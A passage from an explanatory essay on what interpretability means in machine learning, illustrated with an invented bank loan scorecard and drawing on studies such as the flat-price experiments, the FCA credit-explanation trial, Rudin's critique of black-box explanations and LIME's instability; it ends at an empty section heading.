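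The explanations helped both people and language models that acted as judges. They raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted many answers without help. Reasoning written before the answer helped about as much as a justification written afterwards. The models explained were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, which are well behind current ones, and the questions were about general knowledge rather than loans.

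Other research has found that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debts were too high, when the real reason was the missed payment. The explanation might still help the applicant predict decisions about other people, if the model usually refuses those with heavy debts. The model would then have become more interpretable to the applicant by Kim and colleagues' definition, but not by Miller's, because the applicant would be wrong about the cause of the refusal.

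## Whether one definition can serve every purpose

If one definition of interpretability applied to every model and every reader, a bank could use it to compare two suppliers' loan models on the same scale. Some researchers think they can write such a definition mathematically. Others think no such definition is possible, or that people who ask for interpretability want something else, such as fair decisions.

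### How researchers and practitioners use the words

Most of the 15 interviewees in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* associated interpretability with a model's inner workings, and ten used "explainability" for accounts of its output, regardless of how the model works internally. Yet seven said the two words were interchangeable. Academic researchers varied more in their usage than practitioners did. Fifteen people who work on language software can't represent the whole field, but they listed unclear terminology among the obstacles to using explainability methods at work.

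Respondents to the survey for *Position* named 40 methods, of which 16 belonged to the most popular class, feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. This is only indirect evidence of disagreement, since people can agree on what a word means and still choose different tools. More direct evidence comes from the paper's review of 617 articles from three leading machine-learning conferences, which found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A language model read the articles and matched the researchers' answers in 22 of 25 spot checks, so these percentages are approximate.

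Most survey respondents managed without an agreed definition. About three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though people who found them useful may have been more likely to respond. But 44% said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. A definition could help, because nobody can test an explanation without knowing what it is supposed to achieve.

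### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a formal definition called inference equivariance. A model is interpretable to a person if two routes always lead to the same answer. On the first route, the model produces an output, and someone translates it into the person's terms. On the second, someone translates the inputs into the person's terms, and the person reasons from there. In symbols:

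τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Here m is the model, h is the person's reasoning, and τ is the translation.

Suppose the bank's software stores the refused application as the codes 1, 1, 0, 1. On the first route, the scorecard turns these codes into 28 points and outputs 0, which translates as "refuse". On the second route, the codes translate as "ratio above 40%, one missed payment, card balances not above 75%, oldest account at least five years old". The officer works out 50 − 20 − 12 + 10 = 28 and also concludes "refuse".

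This turns the earlier definitions based on prediction into an equation that includes the reader. It also allows for degrees of interpretability. Suppose another officer believes that the scorecard refuses everyone with a ratio above 40% and approves everyone else. If no applicant has more than one missed payment, the four codes have 16 possible combinations. This officer's rule matches the scorecard's decision for 12 of them, so the scorecard is partly interpretable to this officer.

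The definition also implies that any model is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a person who can reason in the right way, though these are hard to find.

### Why nobody can check every case

The equation has to hold for every possible input, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of inputs. Four facts give 16 combinations, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion. A tiny image of 100 black or white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions, which is far too many to check. (Barbiero and colleagues incorrectly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 50 orders of magnitude larger.) Testing a sample doesn't guarantee that the equation holds for the rest.

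Barbiero and colleagues make the check manageable with three assumptions. The first is that a small set of concepts, C, keeps nearly all the information in the inputs, X, that matters for the output, Y:

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The second assumption is that once a person knows the concepts, no other input reveals anything more about the output:

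I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ outside C

The third is that the translation is sound, meaning that the model's concept and the person's word for it apply to the same cases. With K yes-or-no concepts, the check then takes at most 2ᴷ steps.

If a loan file holds 40 facts but the decision depends on only four, the bank needs to check 16 combinations instead of 1.1 trillion. With a scorecard, the bank can confirm that only four facts matter by reading its four lines. With a neural network, someone would first have to show that the other 36 facts never affect the result, which is much of what the bank wanted to find out. The assumptions are therefore more useful for designing a new model than for testing an existing black box.

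### When a correct prediction isn't enough

Suppose the officer's screen swaps two labels, showing "card balances above 75%" when the oldest account is under five years old, and vice versa. Either fact leaves an applicant 10 points worse off, so the officer still predicts every score correctly. But the officer will tell people with high card balances that their accounts are too new. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

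In a follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when the model or its inputs are rewritten.

| Condition | What it requires | A loan model that fails |
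|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The reader can work out the output | The scorecard, for an officer who knows only the 40% rule |
| Information invariance | The model keeps only the information it needs for the task | A network that carries all 40 facts through its calculation when four would do |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts mean what the reader's words mean | The scorecard with two labels swapped |
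| Structural invariance | The model is of a kind the reader can reason about | A model full of interactions, for a reader who can only add up points |

They illustrate the last condition with a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two facts is true. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce its output, because if each fact raises the total by itself, both together must raise it further. A researcher who can also imagine the total falling when both facts are true can reproduce it. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

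Applying the formal definition requires knowing which kinds of model each reader can reason about. A bank would have to find this out by testing applicants, so the definition doesn't remove the need for experiments with people. Barbiero and colleagues also hypothesize that four conditions are enough, and say that researchers can add more if new requirements emerge. This makes the framework adaptable, but also harder to prove wrong.

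### Description length and separate definitions

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) instead liken interpretability to a model's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model. The scorecard needs only a few lines of code, while a network with seven billion weights needs many gigabytes unless somebody finds a way to compress it. The particular numbers usually matter little. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different constant, as would the scorecard if a missed payment lowered the score by 13 points instead of 12.

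The comparison between interpretability and Kolmogorov complexity has limits. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and a short program can still be hard to follow. A pseudo-random number generator may take only a few lines of code, yet people can't predict its output in practice. Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability subjective, whereas a program's length doesn't depend on who reads it.

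They reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to existing knowledge of its subject. A rule that refuses every application with an odd reference number is very short, and so highly interpretable, but nothing known about lending explains it. They also count access, openness and documentation as part of interpretability, so a secret scorecard would be uninterpretable to the applicant however simple it was. This suits scientists who need to reproduce each other's work, but for a bank it merges interpretability with disclosure, and problems with the two need different remedies.

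*GFGE* defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations, and also defines post-hoc interpretability and the explainability of a result. Data are interpretable if a person can tell what the features mean and how they were measured. A model is interpretable if a person can understand the parts of it that bear on their question, and an explanation is interpretable if its recipient can understand it. The officer might know what "oldest account" measures and follow all the points, while the applicant doesn't understand the phrase "insufficient credit depth" in the letter. The bank should then rewrite the letter and leave the model alone, which a single verdict on the whole system might not have made clear. Zhong describes the definitions as capacities that depend on the observer, not as scales of measurement, so the bank would still have to test whether applicants understand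 the new letter.

### Murphy's case against a universal definition

In a 2023 textbook, Murphy claims there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. Barbiero and colleagues connect this claim to the common observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task.

Loan models show why this objection is serious. A loan officer might find the longer of two scorecards easier to predict, while an applicant finds the shorter one easier. A formula based only on the model must rank the scorecards the same way for both, so its ranking will be wrong for one of these people. Feature counts and description length both have this problem.

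In their 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues conceded that their definition was not universal. They later replied that their conditions refer explicitly to a human user, so the mathematics can be universal even though the verdict varies from person to person. This answers the objection in a limited sense. Defining "affordable" as "costing no more than the buyer can pay" likewise covers every buyer, but nobody can apply that definition without knowing the buyer's budget.

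Murphy is therefore right about any formula that takes only the model as its input. A formula could also take the reader as an input, but describing the reader would then be most of the work. The field has not settled on a formula either. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of brain-imaging research, reports that AI still has no formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

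### Krishnan's case for pursuing the goals directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. Krishnan argues that the term lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. People also often want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. When they call their difficulty a "black box problem", they mistake the lack of one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself and may overlook other solutions.

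Knowing how a model works may not give people the justification they want. Krishnan compares this to asking a person for the reason behind an answer and being told how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*).

The case of the applicant whose credit record wrongly lists a missed payment supports Krishnan's argument. The applicant needs to see the file, find the mistake, have it corrected and apply again. These steps would work equally well if the model were a neural network that nobody understood.

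A regulator looking for discrimination also doesn't need an interpretable model. The regulator needs the decisions, the repayment records and the borrowers' ages, but not the points, to find out that the scorecard wrongly refuses younger borrowers twice as often as older ones. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues that knowing exactly how a model uses harmless-looking variables isn't enough to certify that it is fair, because those variables can be proxies for sensitive ones.

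Even interpretability researchers accept that there are other ways to hold a system to account. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez list interpretable models alongside openness about data and processes, inspection of outputs, performance tests before and after release, and properties guaranteed by design. A bank could use several of these on the same model.

Robbins, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, goes further and argues that requiring explanations makes AI redundant, because explanations only help people who already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision, and those people could program the decision directly. This argument is less convincing for lending. A bank may know that debts are an acceptable consideration and religion isn't, without knowing whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 12 points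 or 30. It can learn the weights from past loans and still use an explanation to check that no unacceptable consideration affected the decision.

Krishnan questions how important and coherent the concept is, but says the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning it.

### What direct tests can miss

A regulator can only compare groups that somebody has thought to compare. Suppose the scorecard had a fifth line that subtracted 8 points from applications submitted between midnight and 5 a.m. This might penalise night-shift workers, whom the regulator's tests probably wouldn't cover. An examiner who read the scorecard could notice the line, ask whom it affects and run the right test.

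Doshi-Velez and Kim defend interpretability on these grounds, arguing that it can help people judge whether a system is fair, private, reliable or robust when nobody can specify those goals completely. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, accepts that fairness metrics can sometimes deal with discrimination directly. It also accepts that interpretability would matter much less if developers could build every ethical requirement into a model, but considers that unlikely. It points out that when a model fails, people need to know the cause to hold someone accountable. If the bank wrongly refuses a good borrower, a record of 95% correct decisions doesn't show whether the fault lay in the credit file, the points or the cut-off.

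The applicant's case is also harder for Krishnan if the payment record is accurate. The applicant then needs to know what to change. The bank could offer a web page where people try out different figures, even if the model is a black box. But an applicant who used the page for long enough would learn to predict the model's decisions, which on some definitions makes the model more interpretable to them. The bank would have pursued the applicant's goal directly, as Krishnan recommends, but it would also have produced a kind of interpretability.

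Someone who starts from the goals can still conclude that a model should be interpretable. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote identifies two things that opacity endangers in medicine, which are a model's ability to work beyond the cases it learned from and how well doctors make decisions with it. One response is to trust a model on its record of reliability, as many people trust a medical test they don't understand. Grote compares this with adding explanations to an opaque model and with using a model that is interpretable by design, and favours the last. A bank might weigh these options differently from a hospital, but Grote does what Krishnan asks by judging interpretability against other means to the same ends.

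### Exact definitions for narrower purposes

Others try to make the vocabulary more precise without covering every use. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, blame much of the confusion on treating interpretability and explainability as the same thing. They define an interpretation, then define interpretability as the ability to provide one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define only the branch of research that looks for causal mechanisms inside neural networks. They require its explanations to be falsifiable, and argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question.

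*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations by what people can do with them. The applicant can change their finances, the validator can retrain the model, and the regulator can order the bank to stop using it. Each needs a different kind of explanation, and no kind includes all the others. An explanation succeeds if the change it recommends works, so the bank could judge its denial letters by whether applicants who follow the advice get their loans.

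*Position* likewise asks researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, and accepts that the statement need not be purely mathematical. Its example of a clear goal is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. If "smallest" means the fewest points, the change for the refused applicant is removing the missed payment, which took off 12 points, rather than lowering the ratio, which took off 20. This is the right advice if the missed payment was recorded by mistake. If the applicant really did miss it, the definition has to exclude changes the applicant can't make, and the answer becomes lowering the ratio.

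## Whether seeing the pathway helps people judge a loan decision

In two large studies, one on flat prices and one on credit cards, people who saw more of a model's workings often missed more of its mistakes. Banks and regulators often want interpretable models because they expect the opposite, that people who can follow a model will notice when it is wrong. On that view, an officer who sees the sum 50 − 20 − 12 + 10 should be better able to question a refusal than one who sees only the word "refuse".

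### One model shown four ways

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021. Participants estimated what flats in one part of Manhattan had sold for, with help from a linear regression, which adds up a flat's features much as a scorecard adds up points. In its simpler form, the model was:

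price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to one of four groups, which had a model with either two or eight features and its coefficients (the dollar amounts that multiply each feature) either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats and the same eight facts about each one. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both models gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour among the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

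After practising on ten flats, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the ten ordinary flats were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
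| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Showing people the coefficients of the two-feature model reduced their errors in predicting its output by more than a third. With eight features, people who saw the coefficients made the largest errors of any group. Both models were linear regressions, which fits Lipton's argument that linear models aren't interpretable by nature. The number of features is a better guide than the type of model to how well people can predict its output, but only when they can see how the model uses those features.

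The researchers had expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one. They found no significant difference. Following the model would have helped, because participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's on average. Having any model reduced people's errors by roughly $100,000, but how the model was presented made little difference. The largest gap between the four groups was $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

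Manhattan prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The results were much the same.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The two-feature model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the flat. The researchers invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet to exploit this weakness. The model's estimate for it is 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, its estimate would be $816,000.

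People who could see the $350,000 figure had the information they needed to object to this price, but in both experiments they stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who couldn't see the figure. The two-feature model also overvalued a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, predicting $1.19 million when it had sold for $649,000. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors on this flat than people who didn't, and people who had no model at all made the smallest errors.

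Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. People who could predict the model's price well had just written down a high price for the odd flat, which may have raised their own estimate. The other is information overload, in which the screen showed so much detail that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

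In a further experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people followed the small, visible model no more closely than the large, hidden one. But this time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's predictions for the unusual flats about as well as people who didn't. Making their own estimates first may have led them to look harder at each flat, and it also gave them a number other than the model's to anchor on.

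The last experiment separated these explanations. Its 800 participants never guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half of them also saw a warning that the odd flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. All of them used the two-feature model. Their average estimates were:

| What participants saw | Three bathrooms, 726 square feet (model: about $1.5 million) | Three bathrooms, 350 square feet (model: about $1.1 million) |
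|---|---|---|
| Coefficients shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

For the larger flat, people without a warning took about $70,000 off the model's price if they saw the coefficients and $180,000 if they didn't. With a warning, both groups took off about $230,000. The remaining gap for the smaller flat was not statistically significant. Showing the coefficients still did harm without the anchor, so anchoring can't fully explain the harm.

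Information overload could explain these results, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does, and two coefficients and a constant are not much to take in. The arithmetic might instead have reassured people: they could see where the $1.5 million came from and accepted it because the sum was right. A warning would help in that case too, by drawing their attention from the sum to the flat. The researchers didn't record how participants reasoned, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They also paid participants a fixed fee, which gave them little financial reason to look carefully.

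A bank could still use the findings by asking officers to note their own view of a file before they see the score, and by having its software flag files with unusual combinations of facts. The researchers suggest both measures, as well as hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them.

The researchers designed the odd flats by reading the coefficients and noticing how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, so they don't conclude that visible coefficients are useless. Participants pricing one flat after another generally didn't use the coefficients this way, but a bank's model validator could use a visible scorecard as the researchers did.

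### Five credit card decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, tested explanations of credit decisions directly. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, report a randomised trial with 8,860 UK adults. The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They then used it to create five applications for a credit card:

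| Applicant | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No debt-collection accounts or late payments; income £40,000 | Accepted | None |
| Four debt-collection accounts, one late payment, 96% of credit limit used; income £21,117 | Rejected | None |
| No debt-collection accounts or late payments, but the lender's data listed one account; income £40,000 | Rejected | Wrong data |
| One debt-collection account, no late payments, 11% of limit used; income £180,000 | Rejected | The tree relied on the debt-collection account alone |
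| No debt-collection accounts, one late payment, 80% of limit used; income £280,000 | Rejected | The tree ignored income |

Participants imagined being the applicant. They read a profile, which they were told to treat as true, and a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They then accepted the decision, challenged it or said they didn't know. They earned money for correct answers.

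Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces them all. For the applicant with an income of £180,000, they were:

- **Data list:** six facts the lender held, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The list included income, and warned that the algorithm didn't always consider everything on it.
- **Features used:** only the debt-collection account, labelled as the most important information, with a note that it had made approval less likely.
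- **Combination:** the debt-collection account again, with its importance and effect, plus its source and the average for past applicants.
- **Combination and rule:** the same information, plus the rule that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts, which means anyone with at least one.

The data list shows the data but not the pathway from the data to the decision. The rule completes that pathway. In the table below, the first results column gives the percentage for people who saw the data list, and the other columns give the difference from that percentage in percentage points.

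| Outcome | Data list | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the missing feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
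| Knew what role the algorithm played | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the data list judged best overall, mainly because they were better at spotting flaws in the tree's logic. Even they did little better than chance when the tree ignored an income of £280,000. Only 31% of people who saw the rule challenged that decision.

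The overall scores also depend on the mix of errors. Two of the three wrong decisions came from bad logic. If all three had come from wrong data, then with the same percentages the "features used" group would have averaged about 95% and the data-list group about 93%. The drops of 3 and 4 points are smaller than the 5-point threshold the researchers set for a meaningful difference when they planned the trial, while the 7-point drop is larger.

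### Wrong data and wrong rules

A missed payment wrongly listed on a loan applicant's record is a data error. The shorter explanations helped a little with errors of this kind, and they also helped people say what was wrong. Among participants who challenged the wrong data, 69% of those with the data list chose the right reason, compared with 80% of those who saw only the features used. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged the decision at all gives about 63% and 75% who both noticed a problem and identified it correctly. Choosing the right reason matters because the lender promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid one.

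The pattern reversed when the tree ignored income. By the same calculation, about 31% of people shown the data list challenged the decision for the right reason, but only 14% of people shown the rule did. People rarely chose the correct label for overreliance on one feature, whatever they were shown. Most chose "failure to consider relevant information", which reasonably describes the same problem.

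Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses for these results. The first is that extra detail hides errors. For the applicant with wrong data, the list had six rows. The other explanations had only one, which contained the false debt-collection account, so the error was easier to see. If this is right, the shorter explanations could lose their advantage with a tree that uses more features, because they would need more rows.

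The second hypothesis is that people who read a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is a good one. The applicant earning £180,000 had one debt-collection account, and the lender followed its rule of rejecting anyone with at least one. The decision would look correct to a participant who didn't ask whether one such account should outweigh everything else.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing the last two groups, whose explanations differed only in the rule. Adding the rule lowered the share who challenged overreliance from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the missing feature from 36% to 31%. It made no significant difference for the correct decisions. Overall, the rule accounts for about 4 of the 7 points that separate the full explanation from the data list.

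The length of the rules also gives some support to the second hypothesis. The rule for the applicant earning £180,000 had one condition, and the rule for the applicant earning £280,000 had four. If extra text were the main problem, the longer rule should have lowered detection more, but it lowered it by fewer points. This is weak evidence, because fewer people had spotted the missing feature in the first place.

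The comparison between the data list and the other explanations is harder to interpret. The list showed the applicant's income of £180,000 beside an average of £43,166, while the other messages left income out because the tree hadn't used it. Participants could find the income in the profile, but only the list repeated it. Some of the list's advantage may therefore come from this reminder, regardless of any effect of seeing the tree's logic. A lender could test this by adding a row for income, marked "not used", to the explanation with the rule.

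### Confidence without better judgement

People with the fuller explanations felt better informed but made worse judgements on average. Of the people who saw the rule, 78% felt they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the data list. A bank that tested its refusal letters with a satisfaction survey would probably choose the explanation that led people to miss the most errors.

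The confidence result comes from asking people how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. Someone who can quote a rule may well feel readier to argue with a lender, even if the same rule makes them less likely to notice a reason to argue. The trial did not measure how sure people were of each judgement, so it can't show whether they knew which decisions they had judged badly.

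Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people's reported confidence in a model did not match how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people given the small, visible model were slightly more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people given the large, hidden one. But they followed the predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

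The rule may also have misled people about who made the decision. The lender's message explained that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff, who could overrule it. Fewer than half of participants understood this, and seeing the rule reduced the share to about a third, perhaps because it ended with an instruction to reject the application, which made the process sound automatic.

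### What the FCA trial leaves open

Every group in the trial received some kind of explanation. Belton and colleagues thought they would learn little by asking people to judge a decision without any information about how the lender made it. The results therefore show that some explanations were worse than a list of data, but they can't show that explanations are worse than none.

The researchers' own simplified algorithm also determined which answers counted as correct. The false debt-collection account is an error by any standard, because it contradicts the applicant's profile. The other two errors are more debatable, since the researchers acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria. A cautious lender might sensibly refuse someone with a debt in collection, even on an income of £180,000, but a participant who agreed with that refusal got the question wrong.

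This doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned people at random and marked everyone's answers the same way. The rule made people more willing to accept those two refusals, but that made their judgement worse only if the researchers' answers were right.

Participants also judged invented applications. A person whose own loan has been refused knows their finances well and has more reason to look for mistakes, but may also challenge a correct refusal. The trial's high scores for accepting correct decisions might not carry over to people who badly need the money.

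### The same model in a different format

Both studies compared different amounts of information, while Huysmans and colleagues compared formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They asked people to solve problems using decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules. In one kind, each condition concerned a single feature. In the other, called oblique rules, a condition can combine several features, as a scorecard does when it compares a total with a cut-off.

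A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each. The invented scorecard fits into seven rows:

| Debt-to-income ratio | Missed payments | Card balances at 75% or less and oldest account at least five years old | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | None | Doesn't matter | Approve |
| 40% or less | One | Yes | Approve |
| 40% or less | One | No | Refuse |
| 40% or less | Two or more | Doesn't matter | Refuse |
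| Above 40% | None | Yes | Approve |
| Above 40% | None | No | Refuse |
| Above 40% | One or more | Doesn't matter | Refuse |

The applicant with a ratio of 46% and one missed payment is in the last row. The row two above it shows the result if the credit bureau removes the missed payment. Reading the table takes no arithmetic, but like the tree, it doesn't show that the applicant was 12 points short.

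Participants using decision tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those using the other formats, and people also found the tables easiest to use. But the tasks tested whether people could use a model, not whether they could tell that it was wrong. The table above might help an officer find the right row without leading the officer to question the 40% limit.

### Which definitions the results support

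Huysmans and colleagues' result favours definitions based on the reader over those based only on a model's form. A scorecard, a tree and a table can make identical decisions, but people may find one much easier to use than the others, and counting their parts can't show which one.

The flat-price experiments support the idea that a small, visible model is easier to predict, and so more interpretable by Kim and colleagues' definition. But seeing such a model didn't make people better at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers can't measure interpretability directly and can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features, and observe what people do. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a bank that says its scorecard helps officers catch errors would need to count the errors they catch; a good simulatability score would not be enough.

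The FCA trial gives the most support to definitions that depend on a person's purpose, such as Zhou and Danks's, because the same explanation can make a model more interpretable for one purpose and less so for another. One question in the trial was which change to the profile would be most likely to get the application accepted, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation. About 85% of people shown the features used or the rule answered correctly, compared with 67% of those shown the data list. An applicant who accepts the refusal and wants to qualify next time is therefore better off with an explanation of what counted, while one who suspects that the lender ignored something important may be better off with the full list of data.

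Both large studies recruited members of the public, who had seen only a few examples. Loan officers see many files, so they may be better at spotting an odd one, or more used to accepting the score. A bank could test this by mixing files with known faults into its officers' work. For example, a file might list a missed payment that the applicant's bank statements contradict. Half the officers would see the points and half would see only the total, and the bank would count how many faults each group caught.

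## Whether an added explanation can stand in for a simple model

A bank that wants the accuracy of a complex model can keep the model and attach a post-hoc explanation to each refusal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should instead use models that people can read directly. Rudin claims that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as in a loan file. If both claims are true, the bank gains little from a black box. If the complex model is more accurate, the bank has to weigh that accuracy against a reliable explanation.

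### Why explanations of black boxes can mislead

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful, because if one were, the bank could discard the model and decide loans with the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

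An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while relying on a feature the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. Suppose a bank's network relies on the debt-to-income ratio, and applicants with high ratios live mostly in a few postcodes. An explanation based on postcodes might match most of the network's decisions even though the network never used them. Rudin would call it a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

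An added explanation also falls short when the officer knows something that isn't in the file. Suppose the applicant has just inherited enough to cover a year of payments. An officer with the scorecard can see that it doesn't count savings and can judge whether they make up for the missing 12 points. An officer who has only a black box's two main reasons can't tell whether the model has already counted savings.

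Some complaints about explanations apply to simple models as well as black boxes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, object that a lender might refuse one person for having "too many accounts open" and approve another with the same number. The invented scorecard can do this too. The missed payment contributes to this applicant's denial, but the bank would approve the same person, with the same missed payment, if the ratio were 38%. The scorecard's advantage is that it also shows the totals, 28 and 48, which explain the difference.

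Rudin accepts that explanations can reveal some flaws. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's health. Rudin says an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed this. Developers looking for faults can run further tests when an explanation looks suspicious, but an applicant refused a loan usually has only the explanation.

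### How LIME works

LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, both give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, as *XALIGN* (2026) describes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of an application, runs them through the black box, and fits a small linear model to the results. The small model's weights are the explanation.

Suppose LIME receives only the invented scorecard's decisions, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and alters only the ratio and the missed payment. If it tries each combination equally often, it fits this model:

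fitted value = 1.25 − 0.5 × (high ratio) − 0.5 × (missed payment)

| Version of the application | Score | Decision | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60 | 1 (approve) | 1.25 |
| High ratio only | 40 | 1 (approve) | 0.75 |
| Missed payment only | 48 | 1 (approve) | 0.75 |
| Both problems (the applicant) | 28 | 0 (refuse) | 0.25 |

If fitted values of 0.5 or more count as approvals, all four decisions are right, but every fitted value is off by 0.25. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure LIME's faithfulness by the average squared error, which here is 0.25² = 0.0625. The small model gives the same four loan decisions as the scorecard but doesn't contain the scorecard's points or cut-off.

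*TRACE* (2026) points out that LIME can explain the same prediction differently on different runs because it chooses the altered copies at random. Suppose one run draws ten copies: two with neither problem, four with only a high ratio, one with only a missed payment, and three with both. The best-fitting weights are then 0.36 for the ratio and 0.72 for the missed payment, so the missed payment appears to matter twice as much. If the run instead drew one copy with only a high ratio and four with only a missed payment, the weights would be reversed. Drawing more copies reduces this variation, but the applicant cannot know how stable the explanation is unless the bank repeats the calculation.

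### SHAP and the two correct explanations

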